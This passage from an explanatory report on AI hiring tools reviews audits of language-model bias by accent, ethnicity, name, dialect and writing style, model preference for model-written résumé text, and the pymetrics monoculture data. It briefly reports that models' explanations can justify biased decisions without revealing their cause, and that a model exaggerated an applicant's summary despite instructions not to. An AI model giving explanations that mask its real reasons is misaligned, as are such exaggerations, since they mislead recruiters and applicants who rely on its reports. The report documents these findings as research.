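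| Reviewing a candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

A score of 2.3 means that changing about 2% of the assessments would give each accent the average result. Only one model showed a statistically significant difference between accents in the candidate reviews of the 406 speakers. In the test with 24 speakers, which had many more recordings, seven models showed a significant difference, but the differences were still small.

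These low scores can't rule out a penalty for foreign accents in general, because neither accent test included native speakers. If a model called all 406 people hard to follow and every American clear, it would still score zero. The measure shows only that the assessments differed, not which accents did better.

Four of the models scored zero in the candidate reviews of the 406 speakers. An exact zero is hard to get unless a model gives nearly everyone the same assessment. The speakers were reading a set text, so models that were supposed to judge an interview answer had little to assess and may have given stock replies. Real answers would give them more to comment on, and an accent might then affect their assessments.

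The University of Washington models also had a different task. Asking a model to rate delivery encourages it to react to the voice, but it can judge competence or pay without doing so. Employers could therefore take the easy precaution of leaving delivery out of the criteria unless the job requires it. Most of the models in *VIBE* were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of late 2026.

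### Résumés without names

A written application has no accent, and hiring systems increasingly remove names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Small Changes, Big Impact* whether the remaining details can still affect an applicant's chances.

The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, for jobs from civil engineer to waiter, and left out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. A language model wrote one plausible but imperfect résumé for each job. They then made 40 versions of every résumé by adding lines on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The added lines suggested that the applicant was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, and a man or a woman. For example, one of the Chinese men spoke Mandarin, was hardware lead of a robotics club and built his own computers. One of the Malay women spoke Malay, taught traditional dance to children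 and performed at weddings. The education and work history stayed the same across all 40 versions.

Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the résumés in two ways. In a direct comparison, each model chose between the original résumé and a version with the added lines, or declared a tie. In a scoring test, it rated each version's fit with the job from 1 to 100.

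Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparison, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. The models agreed fairly well on the order of the groups, so one or two unusual models don't explain the result.

The table shows the average result of the direct comparison for each ethnicity, with a tie counted as half a win. The last column shows how many of the ten profiles for each ethnicity list an activity with a rank or leadership position, such as captain, sergeant or president.

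| Ethnicity | Win rate against the original | Profiles with a rank or leading position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 |

All four groups beat the original, presumably because a résumé with some interests looks more complete than one with none. The gap between the best and worst groups is about five percentage points.

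The last column suggests that leadership roles, rather than ethnicity, might explain the ranking. Tan and colleagues treat the added lines as irrelevant to the job, though they acknowledge that a robotics club, for example, might signal a useful skill. But the Chinese profiles also list many team captains and club presidents, while the Malay profiles list none. A recruiter who couldn't tell a Malay name from a Chinese one might still prefer applicants who had held these roles, and would then rank the groups in much the same order.

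The researchers reply that the order of the groups was similar in jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and mixed jobs. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that robotics suits engineering jobs, but it doesn't address leadership, which looks good in almost any job. Their smaller test with four models is a better defence because it added only the line on languages. The Chinese version still had the highest win rate with all four models. Its lead over the lowest group was 13.3 percentage points with GPT-5 mini but only 0.8 with Mistral Small 3.2.

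Even that result is open to interpretation. About 74% of Singapore's population is Chinese, so Mandarin may be useful at work even when an advertisement doesn't mention it. A shop with many Mandarin-speaking customers has a fair reason to value the language. For a job with no customer contact, the same preference would disadvantage Malay and Indian applicants for no good reason. A model given only a job description can't always distinguish these cases.

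### How the models recognised ethnicity

Tan and colleagues also asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect guesses and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 for ethnicity with all the added lines visible and 0.13 without them. With only the line on languages, it scored about 0.97.

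Gender was harder to guess from any one line. The same model scored 0.47 when given only the languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering added and 0.98 with hobbies added, so several weak clues together were enough to identify men and women almost perfectly. An employer who deletes only the hobbies still leaves plenty of clues to gender. Deleting only the languages probably wouldn't hide ethnicity either, since some of the other lines mention volunteering at a mosque or belonging to a Tamil language society.

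Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore were given the same clues and guessed every ethnicity correctly once they had seen all the lines. They didn't choose whom to hire, though, so the study has no human baseline for the models' preferences.

A model that can guess ethnicity doesn't necessarily use it to score applicants. The prompt for the guessing task included an instruction to rely on stereotypes, while the hiring prompts didn't mention ethnicity. A model that gives extra credit for Mandarin will favour Chinese applicants even if it never classifies them as Chinese. Malay applicants are at a disadvantage whether the model scores ethnicity or Mandarin, but the remedy differs. An instruction to ignore languages the job doesn't need might reduce a preference for Mandarin, while an instruction to ignore ethnicity might not.

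In the scoring test, all 41 versions of a résumé should have tied for the top score, since the researchers meant the additions to be irrelevant. On average, a group reached the top score only about 30% of the time. The best and worst groups differed by only about six percentage points, so most of the variation was not between groups. That variation could still keep an applicant from being invited if the employer invites only those with the highest score.

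The prompt had told the models to use the full range of scores and be precise, which might have led them to score identical candidates differently. The researchers checked this with four smaller models by removing the instruction, and then by telling the models to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups hardly changed, from 6.7 percentage points to 6.4 after the first change and 6.1 after the second.

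### Why asking for reasons didn't help

Employers may want a model to explain its scores so that recruiters can check them and applicants can contest them. Tan and colleagues repeated both tests but asked for two or three sentences of reasons before each verdict. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the direct comparison and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring.

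With explanations, the gap grew for nine models and shrank for the other nine in the direct comparison. In the scoring, it grew for ten and shrank for eight. Chance could easily produce the small increase in the averages, so these results don't show that explanations generally make models less fair.

Giving reasons could still widen a gap in some models. When two résumés list the same degree and jobs, the added lines are the only difference to write about. After praising the robotics club, a model may choose the applicant who belonged to it when it would otherwise have declared a tie. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models' explanations justified a biased decision without revealing its cause. A recruiter who reads such an explanation may trust the score more than it deserves.

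### Names and pronouns

Audits that change only an applicant's name often find a small advantage for women and minorities. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes one by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues that used interview transcripts as well as résumés. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral evaluate the applicants. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompts or left out the transcripts.

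Tambe and colleagues had first compared how often different groups passed, but the results were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. A matched test is more precise because it compares each applicant with themselves. As an invented example, suppose scores vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the difference between two versions of the same transcript has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The margins of error with 100 applicants in each group, or 100 matched transcripts, are

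$$1.96 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{100}} \approx 0.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.96 \times \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.04$$

The matched test could detect a gap of 0.1 points, which would disappear in the noise of an ordinary comparison between groups.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for women in Japanese résumés. The researchers converted 60 real, anonymised résumés into the *rirekisho*, a standard Japanese format that uses formal and modest language. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's and 12 men's first names, always with the common surname Sato. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse.

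Women's names raised the score by an average of 0.16 points (plausible range 0.12 to 0.20), equivalent to one extra point on about one résumé in six. GPT-4o favored women's names most consistently, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference. Women's names also raised the score for fit with Japanese workplace culture by 0.14 points.

Women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so the models were not copying Japanese practice. Hoffstedde and colleagues raise the possibility that developers overcorrected when they trained models not to discriminate against women, and Tambe and colleagues raise the same possibility for race and gender in their audit. Neither study tested it, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

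In the Japanese study, an instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the advantage, but the software used to remove it caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests. A real *rirekisho* also includes a photograph, so deleting the name wouldn't hide the applicant's gender from a model that could see the whole document.

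An earlier study found almost the reverse. *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (University of Washington, 2024) reports significant racial and gender bias in how three language models ranked résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time. They never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

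The date may explain some of the contrast, but the task was also different. That study tested retrieval, in which software picks out the résumés that best match a job description. Developers train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers, and this training may have little effect on a model that only measures how closely two texts match. The percentages are also hard to compare with differences in ratings, because 85% measures how often the models preferred a white name, not how strongly. A tiny but consistent preference could produce the same figure.

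Such bias may remain even when a person makes the final decision. In another University of Washington experiment, 528 people selected job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. They showed little racial bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were biased, their choices showed the same bias.

### How a name can help while other markers hurt

The name audits and the Singapore study also differ in their results for women. In the Singapore scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, but this need not mean that the models preferred men. A woman's name adds only a sign of gender to a résumé, while the lines that Tan and colleagues added also described what the applicant had done. Some of the men repaired electronics or led a team, and some of the women had hobbies such as visiting cafés for Instagram or caring for younger siblings. A model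 could give a small bonus for a woman's name and still score these women's profiles lower.

Tests of dialect suggest that a model may also treat an open statement of identity differently from an indirect sign of it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues gave models sentences with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English. Most models associated the African American versions with worse adjectives than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s, but used more favourable adjectives when the prompt named the race. An article on the website of NALT Black Church reports that the models also assigned these speakers to less prestigious jobs. African American English differs from standard American English in both its speakers' race and its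 prestige, so Abdullah and Orji added standard Nigerian English, which has high prestige, and Nigerian Pidgin, which doesn't. Compared with standard American English, the ten models they tested were about 17% more likely to produce negative adjectives for African American English and 13% more likely for Pidgin, but 15% less likely for standard Nigerian English. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from race. Orji told Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) that any difference had to come from the dialect, because the meaning was the same, but some of it may reflect unfamiliarity rather than prejudice, since Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely. The adjectives described tenants, neighbours and roommates, so the study doesn't show how the models would treat job applicants, and the effects were only modestly larger than those of changing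 a liking for red to a liking for blue.

Names and style can also pull a group's scores in opposite directions. The earlier formula for the style gap covers only how applicants talk. With a name or an accent included, the gap between groups A and B becomes

$$\text{gap} = G + m$$

where *G* is the part that comes from style and *m* is group A's advantage from the marker alone, when the words are identical. An audit that changes only names measures *m*, because both versions have the same style.

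Suppose group A leads by 0.40 points because of style, while the model adds 0.05 points to anyone with a name from group B. Then *G* is 0.40, *m* is −0.05 and the gap is 0.35. A name audit would correctly show a slight advantage for group B, even though its members score well below group A's. If the employer then removed the names to be fair, the gap would grow to 0.40.

Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored Indian transcripts well below British ones without seeing any names, and that substituting names in the Indian transcripts had little effect. An employer who tests only names could therefore conclude that its scorer is fair and miss a much larger gap.

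To measure both parts, an employer would need to run two matched tests on the same real interviews. In the first, the employer changes the names, or has actors record the same answers in different accents, to get an estimate of *m*. In the second, the employer rewrites each answer in another style, without changing the facts, to see how many points the style is worth. To get *G*, the employer would also need to know how often each group uses that style.

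## When applicants use language models too

Applicants can also use language models to rewrite their own answers. Before a recorded interview, the clinic worker could paste her "we" account into a chatbot, ask for a stronger version and rehearse it. A rehearsed answer suits the one-way format. One applicant in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviewers, called this format "performing to silence".

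If scorers unfairly penalise applicants for how they present themselves, using a language model is an easy way to avoid the penalty. But it could make the penalty worse for everyone else. Applicants who take advice from similar models may end up sounding alike, so those who present themselves differently would stand out more.

### Indian and American writers with the same suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a model's suggestions make people from different countries write alike. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans, who had all lived only in their own country, wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. None of the tasks was a job interview. The researchers randomly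 chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and writers could accept it with the Tab key or keep typing.

To measure similarity, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts with embeddings *a* and *b* is

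$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. Between Indian and American texts on the same topic, average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Text length can distort this measure, as *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns, but all four groups wrote texts of similar length.

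The rise doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions brought the Indians closer to the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans closer to the Indians' by 0.12. It is hard to tell whether the difference is real, because the analysis treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

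The emails provide clearer evidence. The researchers trained a simple program to predict from an email's embedding which of the two countries its writer came from. It was right for 82.9% of the emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by answering "Indian" every time. The email is also the most like a job application of the four tasks, because the writer wants something from a person with power over them.

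Without suggestions, one Indian described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, and another described a Malabar-style biryani with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. With suggestions, Diwali became a time of "happiness and warmth" and biryani had "rich flavors and spices". The Indians' vocabulary also became more varied, which removed a difference between them and the Americans. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

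Both groups also worked faster. The Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds and the Americans' from 232 to 161, and the difference between these savings was not significant. The abstract nevertheless reports a greater gain in efficiency for Americans. That claim rests on writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions, which is lower for people who write slowly to begin with or accept many suggestions, and the Indians did both. Indians also edited suggestions in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 percentage points. The study therefore gives better evidence that suggestions changed how Indians wrote than that they helped Indians less.

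*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) extends this research from short suggestions to whole drafts, which are closer to what an applicant gets from a chatbot.

### Models choosing between résumé summaries

Adopting a model's style helps applicants only if the scorer favors that style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 real résumés from before chatbots became common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The same model then compared its summary with the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger candidate.

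After adjusting for features such as length, tone and choice of words, the researchers report a preference of 67% to 82% for the larger models. These figures are not the share of choices that went to the model's own text. If *p* is that share, the reported bias is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

so the models chose their own summaries about 83% to 91% of the time.

Part of this preference was probably reasonable. One applicant's summary covered a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version listed a degree, two languages, Microsoft Office and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. All of that was in the résumé, but a judge who saw only the summaries would learn much more from GPT-4o's.

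Xu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they told the models only to polish the applicant's summary, without adding or removing anything. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often each model chose its own version.

| Model | New summary written from the résumé | Applicant's summary, polished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 82% |
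| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |

The preference is weaker in the second column but still strong. Polished text may also be clearer, and the statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. To check, the researchers had 18 people compare pairs of summaries from the first test. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries even when people thought the applicants' were better.

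"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for most of this effect, because the models seem mainly to have favoured model-written text in general. When the choice was between two models' summaries, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, Llama showed little preference for its own, and only DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over both rivals'. An applicant could therefore gain much of the advantage without guessing which model the employer uses. The choice of tool may still matter, since *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found a preference for some models' cover letters regardless of the candidate's quality.

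To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates in two versions, one with the applicant's own summary and one with the model's, and the model chose four of the ten. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. At 60%, model-written summaries would take about 2.5 of the four places and human ones 1.5. The effect could be smaller in a real pool, because here every candidate competed against a copy with the same qualifications, so the model could distinguish the two only by style.

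The researchers also tried two ways of reducing the bias.

| Model | Bias before | After an instruction to ignore who wrote the text | After a vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Only the vote cut the bias by more than half for all three models, and it may have done so largely by adding noise. The two small models' choices were only weakly related to anything the researchers measured about the text. If coin tosses had replaced those choices, the vote would match the large model's choice whenever at least one coin agreed with it, which is three times in four, and the bias would fall by exactly half. The large model's advantage over chance in picking the better candidate would also halve. Xu and colleagues report how far the bias fell, but not whether the vote still picked good candidates.

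### The loop, step by step

Together, these findings suggest that there may be a loop in which models propose a style, applicants adopt it, models reward it, and other styles become rarer. Researchers have measured parts of each step, mostly in writing, but no study has measured all the steps together.

The résumé experiment includes an example of models suggesting a style. One applicant wrote of being "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction and contribute to company success". Llama 3.3 70B, despite instructions not to exaggerate, changed this to "delivering exceptional customer satisfaction and driving company success". Four of the nine models began their versions with "Results-driven". One example can't show how common this is, and nobody seems to have counted how often models change "we" to "I" when improving interview answers. These tendencies could come from the models' training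 text or from later ratings, as with the models that score applicants.

Applicants do adopt such text. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, accepted suggestions made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a cover-letter writing tool that the job site Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Workers used it for 16.8% of all letters in the study and sent most of its drafts with little or no editing. In a recorded interview, by contrast, an applicant has to remember the new version and say it convincingly.

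The evidence that models reward the style is strong for résumé summaries but indirect for interviews. The models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested gave higher scores to confident answers, but Rao and colleagues found that self-promotion explained little of the gap between British and Indian transcripts. A direct test would have a model score both applicants' own answers and versions polished by another model.

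Some evidence suggests that other styles are becoming rarer, though it doesn't come from job applications. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts and found weaker traces in those written since language models became common. Rewriting the abstracts with a model weakened the traces further. The paper calls this further weakening an upper bound, since real authors don't have a model rewrite everything. Agarwal and colleagues add that such text may later become training data and strengthen the models' leanings, but their experiment did not test this.

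A simple formula shows how quickly the loop could work if every step held. Let $p_t$ be the share of applicants who use the models' style in hiring round *t*, and let *r* be how many times likelier they are to make the shortlist. If the next applicants copy the people on the shortlist, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = r\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

If the style starts at 20%, it would pass 50% after seven rounds when *r* is 1.23 and after three when *r* is 1.6. But applicants rarely see who was shortlisted, so they could hardly copy the shortlisted applicants this closely.

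The reward may also shrink as the style spreads. After Freelancer.com introduced its tool, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It fell further among experienced employers, who may have been quicker to notice that a well-matched letter no longer meant much. In the formula, *r* moves towards 1 and the loop stalls. A model with fixed criteria will keep rewarding the style until someone changes the model or the criteria, so the loop is more dangerous where software alone does the first screening.

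### Writing help as a remedy

People who write in a second language often face a penalty even when they don't use a chatbot. In Orita and colleagues' study of Japanese emails, people and models both rated learners as less competent than native speakers who said the same things. A tool that corrects the language without changing the content could remove some of that penalty.

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, tested writing software in a 2021 field experiment with 480,948 new jobseekers on an online job market. A random half got software that underlined errors and suggested corrections as they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The software could not write a profile for them. Jobseekers with the tool were 8% more likely to find work in their first month (plausible range 3% to 13%), and those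 who found work earned 10% higher wages than hired jobseekers without it. Few newcomers found work, so the 8% increase was a rise from about 3.1% of jobseekers to 3.3%.

More than 80% of these jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language. The tool's help with English raised their chances of finding work by 8.4%, compared with 7.4% for those in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, a difference well within the margin of error. Jobseekers in those four countries were about twice as likely to find work as the others, with or without the tool.

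In an earlier version of the paper, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) give two reasons why good writing might get people hired. It may help employers see what an applicant can do, or it may itself be a sign of ability. If it is a sign of ability, the tool would make weaker workers look more able than they are, and employers would be disappointed after hiring them. Employers rated workers with the tool 8.56 out of 10 on average and the others 8.63, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that clearer writing helps employers judge ability.

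The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look, because only about one in 14 of the hired workers who had the tool got the job because of it. If these extra workers accounted for the whole difference in ratings, their average would be about 7.6, with a plausible range of roughly 5.4 to 9.8, so they could have been noticeably worse than the others, or better.

Tools that write the whole text may help weak writers more. Cui and colleagues found that workers whose letters had been the least tailored improved the most. But as employers paid less attention to letters, they relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. That favours people with a record on the site. Immigrants could be disadvantaged in a similar way if they learn to give polished interviews just as employers stop trusting polish and start asking for local references.

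Interview coaching by language model is newer, and there is little evidence that it helps people across cultures. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SimInterview*, built a coach for the English-speaking and Japanese job markets. They describe the English-speaking market as valuing individual achievement and the Japanese market as valuing long-term fit with the organisation, so a good coach would have to give different advice for each. Twenty candidates tried it and were mostly satisfied, but that doesn't show they became better at interviews. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolyInterview*, describe a coach that asks follow-up questions and assesses what applicants say, how they sound and how they behave on camera. It had 101 accounts and 1,564 practice sessions. Follow-up questions could be especially useful to applicants who, like Renard, answer in general terms. No study seems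 to have tested whether such practice narrows a gap between cultural groups.

### The cost of someone else's manner

Even when coaching works, it requires more effort from some applicants than from others. In Kellogg's *International Student Recruiting* (2021), a language coach at the American business school reports that international students often feel that promoting themselves is bragging and goes against their cultural norms. An applicant who grew up with the dominant norm can use that preparation time to focus on the job itself.

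The new style may also be less truthful. If the clinic worker and a colleague found the fault together, "I merged the calendars" takes credit from the colleague. A chatbot doesn't have this information unless she provides it. She would also have to defend the claim if a live interviewer asked about it later, and in a small workplace the colleague might hear of it.

A style that suits one employer can also put off another. In the experiment by Schmid Mast and colleagues, the Swiss recruiters gave the self-promoting applicant almost no advantage. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a direct, informal email could cause trouble with a superior in a culture that expects formality. Someone who applies both at home and abroad may therefore need two styles, but a chatbot tends to offer one unless asked for another.

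Finally, applicants can lose details that make them memorable. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, warns that writing help can hide markers of culture and identity, and reports that application essays are converging on the stories institutions expect. For a job seeker, a memorable detail might be the reason the two reception desks kept separate calendars. If she cuts it to reach the result faster, she may also cut the evidence that she understood the problem.

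These drawbacks are smaller when coaching adds missing information, such as what the clinic worker did herself, instead of deleting her hedges. Employers could also reduce the need for coaching. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends matched tests of writing style, so that systems don't treat polished writing as evidence of qualification.

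## One scoring system for many employers: the pymetrics data and discrimination law

An unfair scorer does more harm when several employers share it. Suppose someone applies to five employers, each of which advances half of its applicants. If the five judge independently, the chance that all of them turn the same person down is

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. If they apply one shared scorer and one cutoff to the same answers, the first result decides the other four, and the chance is 50%.

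An applicant passes an average of two and a half of the five screenings whether the employers share a scorer or score independently. With a shared scorer, however, half of the applicants pass all five and the rest pass none. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and any two employers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, one applicant in six fails all five screenings.

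A preference for one style adds to this. In the invented example of groups A and B, style alone lowered group B's scores by 0.38 points, so only about 32% of group B passed, compared with half of group A.

| How the five employers score | Group A: turned down by all five | Group B: turned down by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, and one of them penalises group B's style | 3% | 4% |
| Independently, but all five penalise group B's style | 3% | 15% |
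| With one shared scorer that penalises group B's style | 50% | 68% |

If only one of five employers is biased against group B, its members are only slightly more likely than members of group A to be rejected by all five. They are about five times as likely to be rejected by all five when every employer's scorer favors group A, even though the scorers share no software.

### What pymetrics measured

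*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on a screening company used by many employers. The Stanford-led team obtained records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Pymetrics scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 short online games, not on speech, and it did not use a language model. The games measured traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. It recommended 58% of applicants for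 the average position, and employers usually rejected the others without looking further.

The study therefore can't show how a scorer treats modest answers or incomplete STAR stories. Its data record what happened to real applicants when one company screened for many employers, and nobody seems to have comparable data for language models.

The games also show how a group gap can arise without names, faces or voices. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana describes a balloon-popping game that measures applicants' tolerance for risk. She passes on a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees used as models were not very diverse. Both explanations are guesses, and Bana says the study contains no causal evidence.

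### Shortfalls for Black and Asian applicants

American guidelines treat a selection method as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
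| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions that failed the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Recommendations missing at those positions | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row shows how many more recommendations each group would have received if it had matched the most successful group at each of those positions. This is about 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants and 3.8% of those from Asian applicants. The Asian total is larger because many more Asian people applied.

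Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms. The researchers used a statistical correction that should keep these to about 5% of the positions it flags. Without it, the share of positions that failed for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The comparison may still exaggerate the gaps slightly, because when a position has few applicants, a group sometimes has the highest success rate by chance. But about 60% of applicants gave no race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave theirs, so they think they undercounted the problem.

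Race is only a rough guide to culture. Many applicants lived outside the United States, with London the most common city, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. The researchers did not know the applicants' first languages.

### Why pooled audits looked clean

Pymetrics had published its own analysis, which pooled all the positions and found no gap large enough to cause concern. The new study got the same result when it pooled them.

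Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains this with warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for each kind of job. The software recommends 70% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 50% of the white applicants for each. The pooled recommendation rate is 50% for both groups, even though a Black applicant for a finance job is only three fifths as likely to be recommended as a white applicant.

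Pooling can also hide a gap without any reversal. If nine equally popular positions recommend 60% of both groups, and a tenth recommends 60% of one and 30% of the other, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95 that looks harmless. This dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than the warehouse example does, because only 0.5% of positions failed the test for white applicants.

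If a company sells one interview scorer to many employers, an audit of their pooled results could likewise find no problem. A preference for self-promotion might do little harm to applicants for jobs with a low cutoff but a great deal of harm to applicants for a few competitive jobs.

### Turned down everywhere

Only 16% of the applicants applied for more than one position screened by pymetrics, but they numbered over half a million. Among those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation. Pymetrics failed to recommend 41.8% of applicants for the average position, so four independent decisions would have left about 3% without one ($0.418^4$). Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten, 4% got no recommendation, which is only about 21 people but compares with roughly 0.02% by the same calculation. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own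 rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

Pymetrics normally reused the record of an applicant's games for up to 330 days but ran each employer's own model on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that an applicant to two pymetrics clients gets the same score twice, but this is true only if both clients used the same model, which applicants rarely encountered. The models were still similar enough for rejections to cluster. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

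The researchers compare this with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that clustering may therefore be a feature of centralised screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Several employers may reject the same weak applicant even if they make their decisions independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. Some of the excess would probably have occurred with 156 unconnected employers.

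Their simulation is more encouraging. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each got a recommendation from at least 52 models. An applicant who kept applying to similar positions would need 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. However, a recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter.

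An applicant can give each employer a new interview answer, but someone who learned to say "we" will probably say it to all of them. A penalty for that style could therefore recur across employers even if nobody stored the recording.

### Nine models that disagree

Employers that use language models don't all use the same one, and models can give quite different scores. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, a July 2026 audit, had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate answers to ten common interview questions. The answers came from a popular online guide for software engineers. The models acted as interviewers at Google, Meta or Amazon and chose one of five ratings: No Hire, Leaning No Hire, Leaning Hire, Hire or Strong Hire. The audit collected 4,600 ratings, with 10 to 50 repeats for each combination of question, company, job level and model.

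GPT-5.4 Pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback Leaning No Hire every time, while GPT-5.4 mini, from the same company, rated them Leaning Hire every time. Across the nine models, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.52. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

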